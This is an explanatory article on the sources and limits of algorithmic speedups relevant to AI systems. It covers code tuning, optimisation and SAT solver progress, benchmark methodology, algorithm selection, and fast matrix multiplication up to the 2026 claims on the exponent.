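All ten versions do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications, and methods that need fewer are a separate source of gains. Using 18 cores only spreads this work across processors that had been idle. An AI with plenty of other work would already be using those cores, so the tuning would speed it up by a factor of about 3,000 rather than 53,000. Replacing plain Python with NumPy, a library of tuned routines, has produced similar gains. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) gives a factor of about 2,990, and *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives more than 3,000.

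### Why both results hold

Scott and Leiserson found similar gains from compiler optimisation. Turning it on made Leiserson's program 3.25 times faster, almost exactly Scott's average for whole-number programs. The rest of Leiserson's 53,000-fold speedup came from choices that Scott held fixed, such as the language, the order of the loops and the number of cores.

Programmers can still find large speedups that compilers miss, which supports the LessWrong commenter's objection that Maxwell's compiler figures hold too much fixed. On Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* page, a simple C program compiled with aggressive optimisation is still 50 times slower than a carefully tuned one. Ordinary commercial software can be inefficient too. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes how its author rewrote a company's recommendation system in C and cut the response time from about a second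 to under ten milliseconds.

But the large speedups reflect how inefficient the starting code was, and each can be gained only once. Leiserson's final version was slightly faster than Intel's professionally written library for the same job, so an AI that already used that library would gain 5% by switching. He warned his students not to expect such large speedups in general. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes future gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", and Leiserson and colleagues expected returns to shrink as programmers explored each computation more thoroughly.

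How much an AI system could gain from code tuning therefore depends on which of its code is still inefficient. The heavy arithmetic in a language model already runs through tuned libraries, because companies that spend billions on chips have a strong incentive to pay for tuning. The surrounding scripts may be as slow as Leiserson's Python example, but they account for little of the total computation, so by Amdahl's law, optimising them would do little to speed up the whole system.

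### Utilisation as a ceiling

How much tuning can still add is fairly easy to bound. Utilisation is the arithmetic a program does per second divided by the most the chip could do. If the amount of arithmetic stays the same, then

largest possible speed-up = 1 / utilisation

Code that runs at 50% of the hardware's peak speed can at most double in speed. The maximum possible speedup was about 128,000 times for Leiserson's Python program, about 330 times for his optimised C program on one core, and 2.4 times for his final version.

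AI companies sometimes publish this figure for training runs. They usually count only the arithmetic the model requires, so calculations repeated to save memory count as waste. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 38–43% for training on up to 16,000 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025) gives 39–44%, depending on the counting method, for the Chinese company DeepSeek's model on 2,048 chips. At those levels, running at the chips' peak speed would make training 2.3 to 2.6 times faster. The practical gain is smaller, because chips have to exchange data and wait for each other, so no real program reaches the peak.

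Using shorter, less precise numbers can raise a chip's peak speed, because the chip multiplies them faster. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, but its utilisation figures use the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the remaining room for speedup could be as much as fivefold. Shorter numbers also increase rounding error, so engineers have to check that the model still learns as well.

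Running a finished model differs from training it because the model produces text one piece at a time, and the chip may have to read billions of learned numbers from memory for each piece. Utilisation can then be very low even when the code is excellent, because reading from memory is the bottleneck. In that case, dividing one by the utilisation would badly overstate the possible gain from tuning, and larger gains have to come from moving less data or serving more users at once.

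### Searching for faster machine code

Compilers improve code by applying rules their designers wrote. A superoptimiser instead searches possible sequences of machine instructions for the shortest or fastest one that does the job. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the idea with a program that tried every sequence in order of length. The program found surprising tricks, including a four-instruction way to tell whether a number is positive, negative or zero. The method is limited by how fast the number of sequences grows with length. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10 billion sequences of length five and 10²⁰ of length ten.

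Later researchers used random search instead of trying every possible program. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, made random changes to a program and favoured those that kept it correct and made it faster. On one multiplication routine used in encryption, the resulting code ran 1.6 times faster than the output of a standard compiler at its highest optimisation setting.

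*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, to write sorting code. AlphaDev played a game in which each move added an instruction, and the reward depended on whether the finished code sorted correctly and how fast it ran. For sorting three numbers, it found a sequence of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routines went into LLVM's standard C++ library, which is used worldwide.

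AlphaDev's code was up to 70% faster at sorting very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. A program sorting a long list uses the short routines only for the smallest pieces, and spends most of its time running code that AlphaDev didn't change. Large gains were also hard to find because programmers had been tuning those routines for decades. Code for new AI chips has been tuned much less, and AI systems have since begun to write it.

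## Optimisation and logic solvers, and the choice among them

A solver receives only a description of a problem and finds the answer by whatever method its developers have built in, whereas a compiler has to keep the method the programmer wrote. Developers can therefore change a solver's method in every release, and users gain the extra speed without rewriting anything. Many old releases still run, so researchers can compare them with new ones on the same computer.

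### Three kinds of problem

Linear programming (LP) finds the best values for a set of quantities when the goal and the limits are all linear, meaning they only add up the quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each fuel to make from a limited supply of crude oil.

In integer programming the quantities have to be whole numbers, and in mixed-integer programming (MIP) some of them do. Solving the linear program, which allows fractions, and then rounding the answer can miss the best solution. Suppose a firm has £10 million to spend on machines. Type A costs £6 million and earns £7 million, while type B costs £5 million and earns £5 million. If the firm could buy fractions of a machine, it would buy 1.67 of type A. Rounding down to one machine earns £7 million, but buying two of type B earns £10 million.

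Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is satisfiable, because setting a and c to true and b to false makes it true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, by writing a formula that is true only if the circuit malfunctions. Thirty variables have about a billion combinations of values, and each extra variable doubles the number.

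Integer programming and SAT are both NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Operational Research* (2023) cites "market split" problems, a family of integer programs that proved especially hard for the standard methods of the 1990s. The speed-ups below are therefore averages over problems that people have collected, and they don't apply to every problem.

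### The 43,000-fold gain

The 43,000-fold algorithmic gain that Sotala cited comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST). Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, had told them about a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003.

The measurement behind this figure almost certainly appears in Robert Bixby's 2017 slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Bixby, who helped develop the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, tested versions of CPLEX on a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and the run took 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version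 was therefore about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version, without any contribution from faster chips.

A computer a thousand times slower would have needed 29,800 days, or 82 years. So the 82-year figure seems to come from multiplying a measured time by a round estimate of how much chips had improved.

The production model was also an unusually good case. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) reported an average algorithmic gain of 3,300 times for LP between 1988 and 2004, about a thirteenth of the gain on the production model. Machines became 1,600 times faster over the same period. For each model he ran three algorithms and counted only the fastest, so some of the 3,300 comes from having more good algorithms to choose from.

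PCAST used the production model to support a claim that algorithms had improved far faster than chips in many areas. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* points out that this evidence came from linear solvers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found algorithmic gains only 50–100% as large as hardware gains.

### Two answers for the same pair of programs

For integer programming, Bixby reported an even larger gain. In 2007 he ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real models using identical computers. He measured the average speed-up from each version to the next and multiplied the results, which gave a factor of more than 29,000.

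Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of those versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 67.9 times. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) lists his result among earlier studies. Lodi's test and the earlier one both stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, so the more than 400-fold gap between their results comes mostly from how they treated models that a solver couldn't finish in that time.

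For example, suppose the time limit is 100 seconds and there are two models. Three successive versions solve the first model in 10 seconds, 1 second and 1 second. Only the third version solves the second model, and it takes 1 second.

Bixby's method compares each version with the next and leaves out any model that neither solves. From version one to version two, only the first model counts, and the gain is 10. From version two to version three, the gains are 1 and at least 100, since an unfinished run counts as 100 seconds. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 10. Multiplying the gains from the two steps gives 100, whereas comparing the first and third versions directly gives gains of 10 and at least 100, with a geometric mean of 32.

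Nobody knows how long the first version would have needed for the second model, so neither figure is the true one. If it would have needed 200 seconds, the true average gain is 45 and the chained figure is too high. If it would have needed a million seconds, the true average is about 3,200 and both figures are far too low. In Lodi's test, the old version solved 15% of the models within the time limit and the new version solved 67%, so the old version's real time was unknown for most models.

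The people who produced these figures also had a commercial interest in them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed the benchmark himself, though it also judges that the time limit made the estimate conservative. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician, has run independent comparisons of solvers since the 1990s. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), he reports that Gurobi claimed at a 2018 conference to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX, based on 99 of the 240 problems in a standard set. Gurobi apologised before the conference ended. IBM and FICO, the owners of the two main rival solvers, then had their results removed from all his benchmarks, and he dropped Gurobi's as well.

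### Progress from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues tested solvers from several companies on one modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver released between 2000 and 2003 with the fastest released between 2017 and 2020. On average, the newer solvers were about nine times faster for linear programming (LP) and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming (MIP).

To isolate the effect of hardware, Koch and colleagues used a routine for network problems that had hardly changed in twenty years. They ran this old code on 16 problems, and the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on the modern computer, a factor of about 20. The speedup was only about half as large when the modern machine's other cores were busy.

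Parts of the test's design favour the algorithms. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the gain credited to algorithms depends on hardware that ordinary computers in 2001 didn't have. The old programs also couldn't use newer processor instructions, and developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems.

A larger effect understates the speed-up instead. Koch and colleagues could calculate a speed-up only for problems that both generations of solvers finished within a day, which left them 105 of 339 MIP problems to compare. In the most recent problem set, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149 and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

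Any speedup calculated for these problems depends on how long the researcher was willing to wait, so Koch and colleagues did not divide one day by 104 seconds and report an 830-fold gain. When they counted each unfinished run as lasting exactly as long as the time limit, the average gain on the set was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Counting a failure as 100 times the limit, as some benchmarks do, gave 8,125-fold. They preferred to report the 50-fold gain on problems both generations could solve separately from the share of problems that only the new generation could solve, which was 62%.

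The second result is hard to express as an amount of computing power. The old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a computer twelve times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. Most of the others needed a better method, and five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved even with the new solvers.

Hardware and algorithms have contributed more evenly to progress in SAT solving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider got old computers and old solvers running again. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. In his 2017 slides, Bixby made a similar comparison for MIP and calculated that the new solver on a 1991 machine would beat the old solver on a new machine by a factor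 of about 300. He based that figure on multiplying the gains from each version to the next, whereas the SAT researchers ran both combinations.

### How the solvers became faster

Most integer programming solvers use branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the problem as a linear program. If a quantity that should be whole comes out as 3.5, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one where that quantity is at most 3 and one where it is at least 4. It solves each branch the same way and abandons any branch that can't beat the best whole-number solution found so far. Solving a hard problem can take millions of branches.

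The dual simplex method made each branch faster. The ordinary simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from one allowed solution to a better one until no improvement is possible. The dual version starts from values that would be optimal if they didn't break some of the limits, then repairs the violations. This suits branch and bound because each branch adds one new limit to a problem the solver has just solved, so the previous answer usually needs only a few repairs. Bixby credited the maturing of this method with a speed-up of nearly 5.5 times in the 1994 version of CPLEX.

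The dual simplex method also shows that theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to speed. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice. Researchers got very good results by replacing the ellipsoid method with the dual simplex method, which has no such guarantee.

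Presolving and cutting planes reduce the number of branches. Presolving simplifies the problem before the search begins, for example by removing a quantity that can take only one value. A cutting plane is an extra limit that rules out some fractional solutions but no whole-number ones.

A tiny problem in Bixby's slides shows why these steps matter. The task is to maximise x + y when 2x + 2y is at most 1 and both x and y are whole numbers, which may be negative. Without the whole-number requirement, the maximum is ½. Branching on x doesn't help, because y can always change to bring the total back to ½, so the search never ends. But dividing the constraint by 2 shows that x + y is at most ½, and because x + y must be a whole number, it is at most 0. The solution x = y = 0 reaches that limit. A customer's model with only 51 variables had the same flaw, and branch and bound had made no progress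 on it after 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

On a supply-chain model, the 1997 version of CPLEX explored 489,870 branches and took about 58 minutes. The 2007 version added 215 cuts, explored 12 branches and took 0.63 seconds.

The biggest single jump came in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX was more than ten times faster than the one before. According to Bixby, mathematicians had published useful ideas for thirty years and commercial developers had used almost none of them, so his team set out to build in as many as possible. Much of the progress credited to 1998 therefore came from ideas published in the 1970s and 1980s. The methods in Jardin and Keyes's later fusion roadmap had also been published before they were put to use.

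Nobody has cleanly divided the total among these techniques. Koch and colleagues explained that one presolving step often lets another remove more, and that when a developer switches off one technique, the others make up for part of the loss.

### Whether returns fell

The table gives the totals as yearly rates, which makes the periods easier to compare. It adds Achterberg and Wunderling's direct comparison of CPLEX versions from 2002 and 2012, which Koch and colleagues also list, and Bixby's chained figure for Gurobi.

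| Problems | Measurement | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Bixby, best of three algorithms | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| LP | Koch and colleagues, best of several solvers | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| MIP | Bixby, CPLEX versions chained | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 90% |
| MIP | Bixby, Gurobi versions chained | 2009–2017 | 43 | about 60% |
| MIP | Lodi, direct | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
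| MIP | Achterberg and Wunderling, direct | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| MIP | Koch and colleagues, direct | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

Returns clearly fell for linear programming (LP). Speed doubles in about 16 months at 66% a year, but takes more than six years to double at 12%. The two studies used different problems, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

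Progress in integer programming slowed much less. The chained and direct rates each fell by roughly a third, and a good part of that fall is due to the tenfold jump in 1998. Without it, Bixby's earlier chained rate would be about 65% a year, close to his later one. Koch and colleagues saw signs of diminishing returns, since each new idea helped a smaller share of problems than the last, but found that every release still brought significant improvements.

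LP may now be speeding up again because of new hardware. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. When Mittelmann updated his slides in March 2026, he included several that did. Over 65 linear programs, the best GPU solver averaged 21 seconds and the best older-style solver averaged 25 on an ordinary processor, so the average gain over the best existing method was small. The gain was larger for PDLP, a method that repeats simple steps and so suits a GPU. It averaged 421 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a GPU version called cuPDLPx averaged 41. The GPU solvers also handled problems with more than 200 million variables.

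### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

All these gains came from people improving solvers, but a user who can't improve any solver can still gain by choosing well among them. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976), the computer scientist John Rice described this task in general terms, using a collection of problems, a set of algorithms, a measure of performance such as running time, and a set of features that are quick to compute, such as a problem's size. The aim is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to choose an algorithm, so that average performance over the collection is as good as possible.

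The best conceivable rule would always name the fastest algorithm. Researchers call this imaginary chooser the virtual best solver, and Koch and colleagues used it for both generations in their comparison. The following invented example gives the running times in seconds of three solvers on four problems:

| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
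| Problem 2 | 300 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Problem 3 | 60 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Problem 4 | 400 | 250 | 700 | 250 |
| Total | 762 | 360 | 828 | 280 |

B is the best single solver for the whole set, with a total of 360 seconds. Choosing the fastest solver for each problem, which is the best any selection rule can do, would cut the total to 280 seconds, a speed-up of 1.29. Problem 1 would run twenty times faster than with B, but the overall gain is small because problem 4 takes at least 250 seconds with any of the three solvers.

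Real rules do worse than the virtual best. If computing the features takes five seconds per problem, the total rises to 300 seconds. If the rule also wrongly sends problem 4 to solver A, the total is 450, which is worse than always using B. Running all three solvers at once and stopping when the first one finishes avoids mistakes, but it takes three times as many processors.

Adding a new algorithm raises the limit. A solver D that took 25 seconds on problem 4 and failed on every other problem would have no value on its own, but it would reduce the virtual best total from 280 to 55 seconds. A self-optimising AI could therefore gain by inventing even very specialised solvers.

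Choosing the fastest solver for each problem sometimes works much better than using one good solver for all of them. When researchers tested a collection of mixed-integer programming (MIP) problems released in 2010, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average speed, but on individual problems the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Every problem could be solved within an hour by at least one of the three. It took several years of development before any single solver could do the same, so choosing well among the existing solvers gave the same benefit as those years of progress.

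In Mittelmann's 2026 results for four GPU solvers on 12 very large linear programs, the most successful solver, cuPDLPx, finished eight. Choosing the best solver for each problem would have finished 11, and would have been 2.6 times faster in total on those eight. Nearly all of the time saved came from two problems, and cuPDLPx was already the fastest on five of the eight.

### Selection and tuning by machine

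Lin Xu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia applied Rice's idea to SAT in a system called SATzilla. They ran a set of existing solvers on many training formulas and fitted a statistical model that predicted each solver's running time from a formula's features, including the numbers of variables and clauses and the results of very short trial runs. Given a new formula, SATzilla first tried one or two solvers briefly in case the problem was easy, then computed the features and ran the solver with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition with solvers that other people had written.

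Automatic configuration adjusts the settings inside one solver, such as how many cuts to add or which quantity to branch on first. Fifty on-off settings have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a configuration program can't try them all. It changes a few settings at a time, tests the result on sample problems and keeps the changes that help. In 2007 Frank Hutter and colleagues tuned a SAT solver called Spear this way. The tuned solver was about 4.5 times faster at checking hardware designs and more than 500 times faster at checking software than it had been with settings its developer chose by hand. In a 2010 study of CPLEX, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown measured speed-ups of about 2 to 50 times, depending on the family of problems.

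Those large gains came from specialising. A solver company picks default settings that work acceptably for all its customers, so a user with thousands of similar problems can do better by choosing settings that suit those problems and giving up performance on everything else. Gains across a mixed collection of problems are harder to get. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that chooses better settings for CPLEX automatically. With it, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 set, more than any competitor in the test. But those problems are public, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would do on new ones.

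Mittelmann's slides warn of possible "over-tuning/machine learning", and he keeps 16 of his 65 LP problems secret. He also shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB problems, which changes nothing mathematically but can change a solver's running time. In his October 2025 test, OptVerse, a Huawei solver that he calls "the AI code", averaged 117 seconds against 133 for COPT, a conventional rival. When he shuffled the problems again and repeated the test, OptVerse took 173 seconds and COPT took 101. OptVerse's tuning may have fitted the earlier order, though differences between software versions could also have contributed to the change.

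### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (David Wolpert and William Macready, 1997) proves a well-known theorem that seems to imply that none of this should work. It shows that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidate solutions, provided that the methods learn about candidates only by checking their scores and never check one twice.

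If two candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are four possible assignments: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A method that checks the left candidate first finds a 1 immediately in two of the four cases, as does a method that checks the right one first. The same holds for larger sets and cleverer methods, because a method's gains on some assignments are offset by its losses on others.

The average gives equal weight to assignments that nobody would want to search. Twenty yes-or-no decisions produce about a million candidates, and almost every way of scoring them is a random list that can't be described much more briefly than by writing it out. A real scheduling problem is defined by rules that someone could write down, so its scores follow patterns. Solvers also use the constraints to rule out whole regions at once, as in the step from 2x + 2y ≤ 1 to x + y ≤ 0, rather than only checking scores.

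The theorem therefore allows large gains on real problems, as long as the problems have structure that a method can use. But structure differs between families of problems, so the best settings for checking software may be poor for checking chips, and a speed-up measured on one family is weak evidence of a speed-up on another.

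## Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two matrices is one fixed calculation, unlike the varied problems that solvers handle. A better method would help every program that relies on matrix multiplication, and neural networks rely on it heavily.

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned numbers to produce a new list. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each output takes 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions, and the network usually does only a few more operations on it. Engineers process many lists at once, which together form a second matrix. Language models also compare pieces of text with one another, again mostly by multiplying matrices. Matrix multiplication therefore accounts for well over 90% of the arithmetic in training and running these models. Its share of the running time is smaller, because the other operations spend much of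 their time reading and writing memory, but much faster matrix multiplication would still speed up most of the system.

### Strassen's method

Cut each matrix into four square blocks. The first has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, and the second has *e* and *f* above *g* and *h*. The ordinary method needs eight block products, because the four blocks of the answer are *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

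- M₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- M₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- M₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- M₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- M₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- M₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- M₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The top row of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ and M₃ + M₅. The bottom row is M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. For example, the top-right entry is M₃ + M₅ = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*, as required.

Strassen's method uses 18 block additions instead of the ordinary method's four, but it saves one block multiplication. This reduces the total work for large blocks, because adding two blocks with *m* rows takes *m*² operations and multiplying them takes about 2*m*³.

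The formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they also work when the entries are blocks, for which *ae* and *ea* usually differ. A program can therefore apply them to each of the seven smaller products, and again to the products inside those. Each halving of the block size multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so the number of operations grows as *n*^(log₂ 7), or about *n*^2.81, instead of *n*³.

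Leiserson's tuned example used matrices with 4,096 rows, which a program can halve twelve times. The ordinary method takes 8¹² multiplications, about 68.7 billion. Strassen's takes 7¹², about 13.8 billion, which is fewer by a factor of (8/7)¹², or roughly 5. A method that took *n*² multiplications with no overhead would improve on the ordinary method by a factor of 4,096.

Strassen's gain is smaller when additions are counted. Using all twelve levels takes about 97 billion operations, against 137 billion for the ordinary method, which is a reduction by a factor of only 1.4. Stopping at 8 × 8 blocks and multiplying those the ordinary way takes 54 billion operations, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. This is better because on small blocks the extra additions outweigh the multiplication saved.

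### Small methods found by machine

Any method for multiplying small matrices can be nested like Strassen's, as long as it doesn't assume that ab = ba, so researchers have used computers to search for small methods that need fewer multiplications. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* describes AlphaTensor, a system that Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022. Like AlphaDev, it learned by playing a game, but in its game each move added one multiplication and the aim was to complete a correct method in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices, two levels of Strassen take 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, or 4.1% fewer, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

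In May 2025 DeepMind announced a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. In a statement quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), DeepMind called Strassen's method the previous best "in this setting". The qualification matters because Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. His method swaps factors, so it works on numbers but can't be nested.

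Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2.0% of them. Nesting the algorithm six times, enough for matrices with 4,096 rows, increases the saving to 12%. The 48-multiplication algorithm used complex numbers, but neural networks mostly use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. About a month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version without complex numbers.

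Additions are a bigger problem. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version that has smaller rounding errors and takes about 9.875*n*^2.7925 − 8.875*n*² operations in total. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that is 121 billion operations, 12% fewer than the ordinary method but 25% more than Strassen's original with full nesting. By these formulas, it would need fewer operations than Strassen's only above about 11 billion rows. Using the new method only once, on large blocks, avoids most of this overhead but saves only the 2%.

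Other searches have had similar results. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole cut the number of multiplications for 6 × 6 matrices by 4.4%, from 160 to 153. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026), in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions*, give the resulting exponent as 2.8075, almost exactly Strassen's. They claimed an improvement of their own but have since marked it as flawed.

The best known method for 3 × 3 matrices still needs 23 multiplications, the number Julian Laderman achieved in 1976 and 15% fewer than the ordinary 27. A method would need 21 or fewer to beat Strassen's when nested. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a recent lower bound of 21 for every number system, so the count could fall by at most another 9%. It also cites a result that 23 is the minimum in binary arithmetic.

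### The record exponent

Other researchers ignore overheads and study only how fast the number of operations grows. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n* that describes this growth for very large matrices. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.376. They used identities that compute several products together, and combined many copies of these identities to save more operations.

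Refining this approach took decades and gained little. Before researchers began using AI systems on the problem, *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) had lowered the bound on the exponent to 2.371339. In August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reformulated the numerical optimisation behind the bound, designed a new algorithm for it and used AlphaEvolve to refine that algorithm. In October *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound to 2.37115924.

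By then OpenAI had made a much larger improvement. On 2 October it released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and credited the proof to an unnamed internal AI model. The proof applied to complex numbers, but *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) give versions of it that hold in every number system with the four basic operations.

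The table converts the exponents into savings for 4,096 rows, pretending that the methods have no overhead:

| Upper limit on ω | Year | Saving over the ordinary method | Fewer operations than the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8074 (Strassen) | 1969 | 5 | 80% fewer than the ordinary method |
| 2.3755 (Coppersmith and Winograd) | 1990 | 180 | 97% |
| 2.371339 (Alman and colleagues) | 2024 | 187 | 3.4% |
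| 2.371177 (Dupont and colleagues) | 2026 | 187 | 0.13% |
| 2.25 (OpenAI) | 2026 | 512 | 63% |

On the same basis, the October step to 2.37115924 was worth 0.015%.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explains how to turn OpenAI's result into an explicit algorithm. The basic trick is a way to multiply one polynomial, *A*, by many others. The program multiplies *A* by the differences between neighbouring polynomials, shifted so that nearly everything cancels when it adds the results. The first and last products remain, and the gap between them has room for part of one extra product. In this way *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results, though each encoded polynomial is one coefficient longer. Repeating the trick in many variables increases the saving. By Pass's formula, the exponent can get arbitrarily close to 2.37 with *c* = 10 and to 2.26 with *c* = 100, but it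 approaches 9/4 only as *c* grows without limit.

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", the usual term for methods that become faster only on inputs too large for any computer to handle. If its constant factor were, for illustration, a trillion times Strassen's, it would be faster only on matrices with more than 10²¹ rows, and such a matrix has about 10⁴³ entries. OpenAI's original proof doesn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's mathematical results, notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The earlier records are also impractical, and Quanta Magazine (2022) described them as being of purely theoretical interest.

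### Between 2 and 9/4

As with Poisson's equation, the size of the answer sets a lower bound, which here is *n*² operations. Markus Bläser raised this to about 2.5*n*² multiplications, so better algorithms can reduce the work for 4,096 rows by a factor of at most about 1,640. The constant 2.5 doesn't affect the exponent ω, which could still be anywhere from 2 to 9/4, though many researchers expected it to be 2.

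On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. Any algorithm that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress networks that check whether a list contains duplicates, until they were smaller than a separate lower bound allows. The preprint also claims that multiplying matrices with *n* rows takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4,096 rows, that would cap the saving over the standard method at a factor of 1,024.

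OpenAI has encoded a proof of the exponent in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Maier wrote that the encoding leaves out algorithms that use division, but Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that it includes them. Kasanmascheff adds that, in an AI-assisted audit, three proof checkers accepted the version without division. The bound for each fixed size has no such check, and *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) treats a fixed-size bound from the preprint as an assumption.

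The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that ω is 2, so his claim and OpenAI's cannot both be right. In early December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported that independent specialists had yet to confirm OpenAI's claim. The Lean check makes it more credible than Sun's, but the rest of the preprint deserves more caution.

The answer matters less for an AI system than the attention it receives suggests. For matrices with 4,096 rows, *n*^2.25 is only eight times *n*². The overheads of the record methods matter far more than that factor of eight, and proving either claim would not reduce them.

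### What AI chips use

AI chips almost always use a carefully tuned version of the ordinary method. In *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*, Weinstein (2026) observes that it is still hard for the faster methods to beat the ordinary one in everyday computing. One level of Strassen removes at most 12.5% of the arithmetic, and three levels remove 33%, so even modest overheads can cancel the gain.

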